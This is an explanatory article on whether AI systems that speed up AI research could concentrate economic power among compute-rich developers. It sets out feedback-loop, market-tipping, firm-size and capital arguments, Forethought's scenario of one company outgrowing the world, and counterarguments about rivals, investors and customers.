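# Economic concentration when AI systems speed up AI research

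## Compute, AI research and what automation changes

Economic concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, an input or an economy's output. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. That work requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity developers use to train, test and run their models. A firm with more compute can run more research, and successful research lets it get more out of the compute it already has. This could give a few firms a lasting advantage, first in AI and then in other industries. Rivals might also close the gap about as fast as the leaders widen it.

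The dispute centres on frontier developers, companies that build AI models among the most capable of the day. They include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google.

### Four uses for the same chips

A frontier developer uses compute to run finished models that answer customers' questions and carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. It also trains new models, in runs that can last three months or more, and runs experiments, many of them small training runs that test whether an idea works before anyone commits a full-size run to it. Increasingly, it also runs AI agents that do research themselves by writing code, launching experiments, watching for failures and reading the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a set of formal models of AI progress, treats compute for training,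 experiments and running AI researchers as separate inputs, since a shortage of any of them can hold up progress.

Chips move fairly easily from one job to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers shifted most of that capacity to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

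That episode concerned chips moving between research projects. Moving chips from serving customers to research has a more obvious cost, because they stop earning revenue that helps pay for future chips. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, its largest operating expense, and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A developer cannot easily avoid the choice by buying more chips, because demand for AI chips still outstripped supply in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, but some of that capacity will not start until between 2028 and 2031.

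### The software feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from Good's passage and separates several feedback loops that he treated as one. The software feedback loop matters most here, and it can run without additional chips. AI systems find better training algorithms, better data or better ways to use a finished model. The developer builds those improvements into its next model, which is a better researcher and finds further improvements.

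Gains from better algorithms are large even when people do most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that such improvements cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

AI could also design better chips, or build more of them, and each would create its own feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to come first, partly because its cycles are the shortest. Training a new model takes about three months, and improving an existing one takes much less. Putting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

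Closer analysis has not supported Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, takes the possibility seriously but lists several constraints. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time however capable the researcher is. Economists summarise part of the balance between acceleration and these constraints in a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which indicates whether fully automated research would speed up, hold its pace or slow down with compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop between AI and AI research was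 not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more people or compute, though they thought it was getting stronger.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can affect economic concentration even if it never leads to explosive progress. A developer that completes each cycle faster than its rivals keeps gaining ground on them, unless they can copy its discoveries.

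### Research labour that a firm buys with compute

Until recently, a developer that wanted more research had to hire more researchers, because chips alone could not replace them. Capable researchers were scarce, took years to train, and could leave for a competitor. With automation, a developer that has a capable AI researcher can run as many copies as its compute allows. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

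The substitution already shows up in budgets. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The median figure comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, which is on the scale of a salary. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly.

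A little arithmetic shows why this could matter for competition. Research needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter about equally. Write L for research labour, E for experimental compute and R for the rate at which a firm makes software advances:

R = √(L × E)

Suppose two developers have equally good people and models, but one has four times the compute of the other. If people do the research and both developers employ the same number, the larger developer has the same L and four times the E, so it makes advances twice as fast (√4 = 2). If AI systems do the research and both developers split their chips in the same proportions, the larger developer also has four times the L, so it makes advances four times as fast (√16 = 4). Full automation increases the effect of unequal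 compute because equal staffing no longer reduces it.

The result depends on the formula, which is a convenient assumption. If experiments matter far more than labour, the larger firm already had nearly its full advantage before automation, so automation changes little. The example also leaves out the ways a smaller rival can learn from a larger one. Automation may also help a newcomer with money but few star researchers, because it can rent research talent by the hour.

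### How far automation has gone

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, and Chan and colleagues report two of them. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

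The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. It then graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. None of it reached full autonomy. Claude investigated how staff did each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, which is a reason to trust the rise over five months more than the exact level.

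The code figure also needs care because writing code is only part of building a frontier model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. A company can automate most of its coding and still depend on people to choose what to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help. If writing code took half of a team's time and AI cut that to nothing, the team would work only twice as fast.

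OpenAI and Google have been less exact about shares. In statements that Chan and colleagues quote, OpenAI said AI assistance was in use in "practically all parts of the company", and Google reported using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though the extent varied by task. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had put in fewer hours than people. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People still did a good deal of steering. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention,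 and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

Hours and lines of code measure activity, but how much faster the models improve matters more for competition. The newest evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluation group, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing and training compute and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

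The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration looks likely. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether AI caused it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Software is only one source of progress, so software advances would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to software, so under the square-root formula the effective labour supply would have to be four to nine times as large. Cotra raised this to about ten times to allow for easy ideas running out faster. Anthropic staff informally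 estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. Both estimates are uncertain, because Cotra relied on the formula and the staff relied on their impressions.

### Concentration and market power

Faster research at one firm can change its market share without giving it power over its customers. Economists therefore distinguish concentration from market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices above cost or shut rivals out.

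A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One takes each firm's share of the market in per cent, squares it and adds up the squares. The index runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. In a market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase always equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which here falls from 3.3 to 2.9.

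The index is a poor guide to how companies behave. A market split evenly between two developers scores 5,000, yet the two may have to keep undercutting each other if customers can switch in an afternoon or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The index also leaves out ownership and supply relationships. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products, have invested in Anthropic, and buy its models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". An index of AI model sales would count the three suppliers as ordinary, separate competitors. The result also depends on which market is measured, since shares of AI revenue, installed compute and the whole economy's output can move in different directions.

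### Three positions and four questions

Some writers expect firms with large amounts of compute to take over a growing share of the economy, as they use their chips to automate research, build better AI and gain an advantage in one industry after another. Others expect the economy to stay spread out because rivals will copy the leaders, investors will fund challengers and customers will avoid depending on a single supplier. A third group cares most about safety and would prefer fewer developers, or limits that all developers accept, to a race in which each firm moves faster than it would like because it fears its rivals. Defenders of antitrust law reply that such arrangements could protect the firms that make them from competition.

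These positions part on four questions:

- Does a lead in compute grow once AI systems do the research, or do diminishing returns and copying wear it away?
- Does a lead in AI carry over to other industries, where a firm also needs factories, customers, data and permits?
- Will developers merge or pool their compute, whether by choice, by contract or under government order?
- Does competition reward firms that release models early and delegate decisions to AI systems with little or no human review?

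## The case that compute-rich firms will take over more of the economy

The case for concentration is a chain of arguments, and few people accept all of them. Economists who study competition supply the early arguments, about why one or two developers might come to dominate AI. Writers on the long-run effects of AI supply most of the later ones, about why that dominance might turn into ownership of factories, shops and banks. The early arguments are enough to predict that the market for AI models will concentrate, but predicting that a few developers will own much of the economy requires nearly the whole chain.

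### Why the market for AI models might tip

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the standard economic account. It studies foundation models, large models that a developer trains once and then adapts to many uses. Training is expensive, and its cost doesn't depend on how many customers the model later has. Adapting the model to a particular line of work adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it costs relatively little per answer.

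High fixed costs favour large sellers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $50 a year to run for each subscriber. In the first year, the average cost per subscriber is $150 with 10 million subscribers and $60 with 100 million. At a price of $100 a year, the larger developer makes a good profit that year and the smaller one loses money, even if their models are identical. Economists call this an economy of scale. Developers also benefit from an economy of scope, because the same model can edit prose, check computer code and give health advice, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

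The argument that a large customer base lowers a developer's average cost was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A chatbot answer took little compute, but an AI agent that works for hours uses a lot for each customer. When a larger share of a developer's costs grows with use, having more customers lowers its average cost by less.

Training costs have pushed the other way. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. If customers pay $30 billion a year beyond running costs, and staying at the frontier costs $5 billion a year, there is room for six developers. If the cost then rises to $15 billion, there is room for four developers if the market has doubled and eight if it has quadrupled. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs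 or expected profits would rise faster. The market has grown since then. They put worldwide spending on generative AI at $3 billion for all of 2023, and Anthropic alone took in almost four times as much in the second quarter of 2026.

Their main worry is that the market will "tip", as the markets for many digital platforms did. Those markets began with rapid entry and years of losses, until most competitors gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra compare the forces behind that history with conditions in AI:

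- Economies of scale and scope are about as large in AI as they were for platforms.
- Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, are much weaker. A ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour signs up.
- Data from users helps to improve models, but it is not the main source of progress. If extra data quickly becomes less useful, it can even help a trailing firm more than the leader.
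- Users tend to stay with the product they know, which protects whoever is ahead.

Unlike platforms, AI also has a software feedback loop, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. They say it may let the leader pull further and further ahead of its competitors, as long as new advances do not become harder to find too quickly.

The paper describes a fiercely competitive market. When its first draft circulated in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. When users compared answers without knowing which model produced them, the top model beat the runner-up only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered running costs, which is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, where sellers of near-identical products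 undercut one another until no profit is left.

Forecasts in this field become outdated quickly. An earlier version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (April 2024), expected two tiers, with some market power for OpenAI and Google at the frontier and strong competition behind them. By November the frontier was crowded. But low prices are weaker evidence against the market tipping toward one firm than they appear, because platform companies also sold at a loss for years, hoping to be the one that survived.

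Vertical integration, in which a firm joins with its suppliers or distributors, could also concentrate the market. A developer might make its own chips, sign an exclusive contract with a cloud provider or build its model into office software. Customers can benefit because a merged firm adds one profit margin, while two separate firms would each add their own. But the merged firm may cut off rivals that depend on it. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. Two years later, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of a similar dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

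### From revenue to compute and back

A better model brings in customers, whose payments fund the compute to train an even better one. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration therefore results from how the industry makes progress and would arise even in a well-functioning market. Developers improve their models mainly by adding compute and data. Early investment brings experience, data and scale, which make later investment more productive.

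Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a leader could attract more investment with far better demonstrations. The leader could also outbid rivals for chips, because better algorithms get more work out of each one. If an hour on a chip is worth $3 to the leader and $2 to its rival, the leader can pay $2.50 and still make money, while the rival would lose money at that price. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them.

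This argument is plausible, but no one has measured how strong the whole loop is. Anthropic's accounts show that current revenue pays for only part of its compute. Its second-quarter revenue was about $46 billion annualized, and its commitments to future compute and infrastructure are about 12 times that. The company is buying capacity with money it expects to earn or raise, and a trailing developer can do the same if it persuades investors of its prospects. The loop through hardware is also slow, since some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered is still years away. Whether a lead compounds at all depends on how much the extra compute improves the next model.

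### One capability for every industry

A developer whose models can do most cognitive work might gain an advantage in banking, law, drug design and retail at once, whereas a company that builds the best aircraft engines gains no advantage in banking. OpenAI and other developers aim for artificial general intelligence, which Korinek and Vipra define as the ability to do any cognitive task that people can do. They write that if developers succeed, "the market for foundation models would be the entire economy".

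Korinek and Vipra call this vision speculative and ask economists to prepare for it as one scenario. They also report the opposite view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over the following decade. They write that if his estimate is right, concentration in AI would matter little in economic history.

Selling a model to every industry would not give its developer ownership of those industries, just as electricity companies supply almost every business but own few of them. To take over more of the economy, a developer would have to charge its customers most of what they gain from AI, or enter their industries itself, perhaps keeping its best models in-house. Both routes are much harder when rivals sell something similar. AI's usefulness across industries makes a monopoly more valuable, but does not create one. Forethought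 gives the example of a German factory that uses American AI to design and build robots. If there is only one AI company, it can charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, but if several compete for the contract, the factory's owners may keep most of it.

### Growth that keeps getting faster

Economic growth has not usually led the largest economy to dominate the others, because they have all grown in roughly the same way. Under exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year. If two economies both double every 30 years and one starts eight times as large, it is still eight times as large after a century.

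Forethought considers what would happen if growth became superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. Today a country can invest its output in machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, it can invest its output in labour too. The added labour produces more output, which can be invested in still more labour. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

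Its model uses a hyperbolic equation. If Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant, the economy's size at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

In this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If k is 0.05, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 10% a year and one of size 1 at 5%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
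|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 9 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 92% |

If both economies had grown at a steady 10%, the larger one's share would still be 67% after nine years. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at ten years, so it can only apply before some physical limit slows growth.

The example also assumes that the two economies don't trade with each other. Most of Forethought's essay is about what happens when they do. Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. A country or bloc has the growth advantage only if it produces more than half of world output.

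The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that others can copy technology the leader had to discover. Rivals can take apart products on sale and train their own models on the answers of models they can rent. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would resist such an effort because each would want to sell abroad.

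### Could one company do it?

No company is close to producing half of world output. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue is about one two-thousandth of a $100 trillion world economy, and revenue overstates a firm's share of output because it includes the value of what the firm buys from others. Superexponential growth would make it harder for a company that small to reach half, so Forethought looks for another way in an appendix on whether a single company could outgrow the world.

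The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain a temporary lead by being the first to automate its research, which would rapidly improve its algorithms. It could then protect that lead by buying most of the world's AI compute, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging its rivals. If the monopoly lasted months or years, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

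Cognitive labour alone does not make steel or deliver food. The company would also need more than half of the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, and it would have to acquire this before another developer caught up. Forethought puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. The company would have to build equipment that builds more equipment. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches

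$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else owns.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Forethought's own estimate for the period just after AGI is about one year. At that rate, the $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime. According to a later note in the appendix, the scenario is somewhat more likely because the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI, which could design faster-growing equipment.

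A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others copy its technology. But it would also have to keep governments from intervening at any point, and they would have strong national security reasons to intervene. Forethought judges the whole scenario plausible "but unlikely".

### Why firms stop growing

A firm can become much more important without outgrowing the rest of the world, but it still needs a way to run many businesses at once. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another on the market. He answered that using the market is costly, because someone has to find a supplier, agree a price and enforce a contract. A firm avoids those costs by directing its own staff, but managing staff has costs too, and they tend to rise as the firm grows. The firm stops growing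 when organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside.

Large organisations are hard to manage from the centre, and Friedrich Hayek gave one reason in a 1945 essay against central economic planning. He argued that much of the most useful information is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper knows what regular customers like, and a shipper knows which lorries are half-empty. No central office could collect all of this in time to use it, so Hayek wanted decisions left to the people on the spot.

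Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) write in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI may weaken this argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a firm can store and move, and it lets a headquarters process far more of that data. They build a mathematical model to show when these changes favour central ownership.

In the simplest version, a headquarters and two local managers run two cafés. Each party decides how much effort to put into things like learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort in advance, so the parties bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Whoever owns a café has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails, so they have more reason to make an effort. Local ownership motivates the managers, while central ownership motivates the headquarters and lets it coordinate the cafés.

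Two numbers decide the matter. The first, λ, is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, so that 1 means no gain. The other, α, is the fraction of the value of extra effort that a manager could obtain without the headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could obtain a fifth of the value on their own, then in the model central ownership is certain to win when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. It can also win below this threshold.

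The proof assumes that headquarters can acquire a local manager's knowledge. If it cannot, as Hayek thought, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café it does not know how to run, and local ownership is better. When AI records that knowledge and transfers it to headquarters, central ownership again offers the benefits of coordination.

A headquarters must also be able to handle what it receives. For N similar cafés, of which it can process information from only K, the condition becomes

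λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 11 cafés and an α of 0.25, central ownership is worthwhile for a headquarters that can follow only two cafés if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 7.15. If the headquarters can follow all 11, that threshold falls to 1.3. Greater processing capacity can thus make central ownership worthwhile even if the businesses have not changed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find some early signs in American retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.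 Across the private sector, the same measure has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales.

Most of these measurements predate modern AI, and a link between technology spending and firm size does not show that centralised decisions caused the growth. National figures can also mislead, because a chain that opens a shop in a new town raises national concentration but may give local shoppers another choice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

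They also describe forces that would keep decisions local. AI systems may handle rare situations poorly, and laws may require a human to decide. Local managers may respond better when conditions change quickly. Knowledge can also spread from headquarters, letting small businesses do what once required a head office. The model leaves out competing firms, so it can explain why a chain would take control of decisions at its own cafés but not why it would outcompete a rival across the street.

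### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents an extreme version of the argument, imagining companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, with skills and judgement intact, or copy a whole team that works well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive. The copies would report what they learned to a central model, which would combine the lessons and pass them on.

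A firm staffed by copies of one AI system would avoid much of what limits firms today. The copies would lose little information when communicating with each other. If they shared one goal, they would also have less of a principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests at the owner's expense. And a successful firm could reproduce itself in a new industry, which human companies rarely manage because they can't copy their people and culture. Dai (2019) made the core of this argument earlier, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*: if copies of one AGI serve one owner, coordination costs fall, and that owner can profitably run much larger parts of the economy.

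In Coase's terms, the cost of doing one more task inside the firm would fall sharply, so firms should grow. Patel asks why a company would pay another firm's profit margin if it could copy the necessary workers instead. But Patel does not think a single giant firm is inevitable. A company needs an outside test of its plans, and in a market that test is profit and loss. A firm that bought almost nothing from others and faced few competitors could gradually go wrong without noticing. Patel gives a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes real AI firms.

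Cheaper coordination would help any firm that can rent a capable model. If supermarkets, banks and car makers all have access to similar AI, each industry may end up with fewer and larger firms, and the AI developers may remain suppliers to all of them. Developers would gain market share in those industries only if they had something their customers could not buy, such as a much better model or enough compute to run far more copies. The argument about firm size, like the argument about general capability, depends on developers having a large and lasting lead in AI.

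### Larger pools of capital

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make a related argument about investors in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Small investors can sometimes beat large ones because they know something that others have missed, but AI makes it easier for everyone to find and interpret public information. If many people spot the same opportunity, the profit goes to whoever has the money to act on it. Investors would then do best by pooling their capital and handing control to a few people or AI systems. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one or very few owners hold most financial and market power, a "capital singularity".

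They acknowledge that the relationship between size and returns was an open empirical question before AI, and they support their claim that AI will settle it in favour of size with reasoning rather than data. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) offers some evidence. Following the economist Thomas Piketty, it notes that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010 because they could hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Privately held firms, which ordinary savers generally cannot buy into, have also increased their share of American corporate capital from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

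Small differences in returns compound. A fortune of $100 million that earns 8% a year grows to about $1 billion in 30 years, while a fortune of $10 million that earns 5% grows to about $43 million. The larger fortune goes from ten times the size of the smaller one to 23 times.

Trammell and Patel argue that a shortage of workers has historically held this process back. As owners accumulated machines, there were too few people to use them, so each new machine added less and wages rose. If machines can eventually do all the work themselves, extra capital stays productive and the shortage of workers no longer limits the process. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring in modern equipment for workers who lacked it. But Trammell and Patel allow that AI could narrow the gap in returns by helping outsiders value private firms or by pooling small savings cheaply.

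Even if they are right, wealth concentrates among owners, which is different from sales concentrating among firms. One very rich investor could own shares in 30 competing companies. Large pools of capital might also fund challengers to a dominant developer. Concentrated wealth is a reason to expect compute-rich firms to take over more of the economy only if investors put most of their money behind the same few firms.

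### The weakest link

The claims in this section have different kinds of support. Researchers have measured the rise in training costs, the growth of large retailers and the higher returns of large endowments, though none of these measurements isolates an effect of AI. Forethought's account of superexponential growth and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account of central ownership are models, so their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The remaining claims rest on argument alone: the risk of tipping, the loop from revenue to compute, the spread of general capability into every industry, firms made of copies and the capital singularity.

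The weakest part of the argument is the step from leading in AI to owning the physical economy. A developer would have to stay far ahead for long enough to build or buy factories, warehouses and power stations, while competitors copy its methods and governments don't intervene. In Forethought's example, the amount of equipment has to double about 12 times as fast as Forethought expects just after AGI. A developer that wanted only a strong position in a few industries would need much less capital and could manage with a shorter lead, but that lead would still have to last longer than it takes to enter those industries.

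## The case that rivals, investors and customers will keep the economy spread out

A developer with the best model still has to pay for chips and win customers. People who expect the economy to stay spread out think these needs will hold the developer back, because its investors and compute suppliers will each want a share of the gains. They put even more weight on competition from rivals. If several developers sell similar models, customers can play them off against one another, and most of the value of AI goes to the businesses that use it. This argument is compatible with very capable AI, because it requires only that no developer stays far ahead for long.

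### A leader that depends on other companies

In AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario, one company automates its research and pulls far ahead. Its executives make nearly every important decision until the US government steps in. Critics reply that no developer could act so freely, because advanced AI will come from an ecosystem of investors, suppliers and customers.

A developer has to order compute long before the models trained on it earn anything. It therefore has to keep raising capital while it grows, and investors can attach conditions. A developer that builds its own data centres still depends on outside investors and suppliers. The Stargate project made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but OpenAI then needed SoftBank's money and Oracle's servers.

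AI developers also need outside businesses to earn revenue. A general model can't process an insurer's claims until someone connects it to the insurer's records, tests it on old cases and decides who answers for its mistakes. Software firms, consultancies and the insurer's own staff can do much of this work, and they keep a share of what it earns. Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise go to research. Under Cotra's square-root formula, a fully automated developer that moves half of its research compute to customers makes advances half as fast. Commercial success could therefore slow the software feedback loop, at least until the revenue buys more chips.

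Anthropic's accounts show how strong the need for money is. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter, partly because it spent $5 billion on short-term compute (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 46% in the third.

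However, a company can need investors' money without giving them control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold most of the non-voting shares. Investors and suppliers can still refuse new money or hold Anthropic to its contracts, but they can't outvote its founders. They also have less leverage while Anthropic has plenty of cash, and Williams notes that only two companies outside banking held more at the end of June.

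The ecosystem argument fits Google least well, because Google designs its own AI chips, owns its data centres and can fund research with money from its other businesses. Its shareholders and customers still matter, but it has fewer outside suppliers that could slow it down.

### Two leaders or five?

Dependence on others matters more when customers can go elsewhere. *The Warring States Period*, a mid-2026 essay for investors, says the market had looked like a race between Anthropic and OpenAI but then opened up. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, released Grok 4.5, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, and Alphabet, Google's parent, was about to launch a new model. The essay counts five credible developers in the United States and ten large ones worldwide.

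A year before the essay, its author expected the cost of training to concentrate profits in a few companies. The essay explains that the author changed their mind because investors readily financed challengers and the lead changed hands quickly. Alphabet trailed in early 2025, caught up by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then again failed to keep pace with its two main rivals.

Rankings from the autumn support only part of this account. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into one index. Its results of 27 October include these:

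| Model | Developer | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | Closed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | Closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | Not yet released |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 | Open |

Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places, so the very top of the market still looked like a duopoly. The market looked more open on individual tasks, with five developers each leading at least one of the nine evaluations, though SpaceX led none. Moonshot's model was the best at one set of tasks in a computer terminal, Google's at automating office work, and Meta's at a test built on documents.

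Google was closer on a second index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two strong developers with a third close behind are enough for vigorous competition, but the market would be much less competitive if one of them dropped out.

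The challengers are also large. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can use money from their other businesses to fund repeated attempts to compete at the frontier, and *The Warring States Period* concludes that the frontier "has reopened, but it has not democratized".

### Why near-equal rivals keep little of the gain

In the revenue forecast behind AI 2027, OpenAI rents out AI researchers for $20,000 a month and AI software engineers for $10,000, while its rivals are less than a year behind. Critics doubted those prices.

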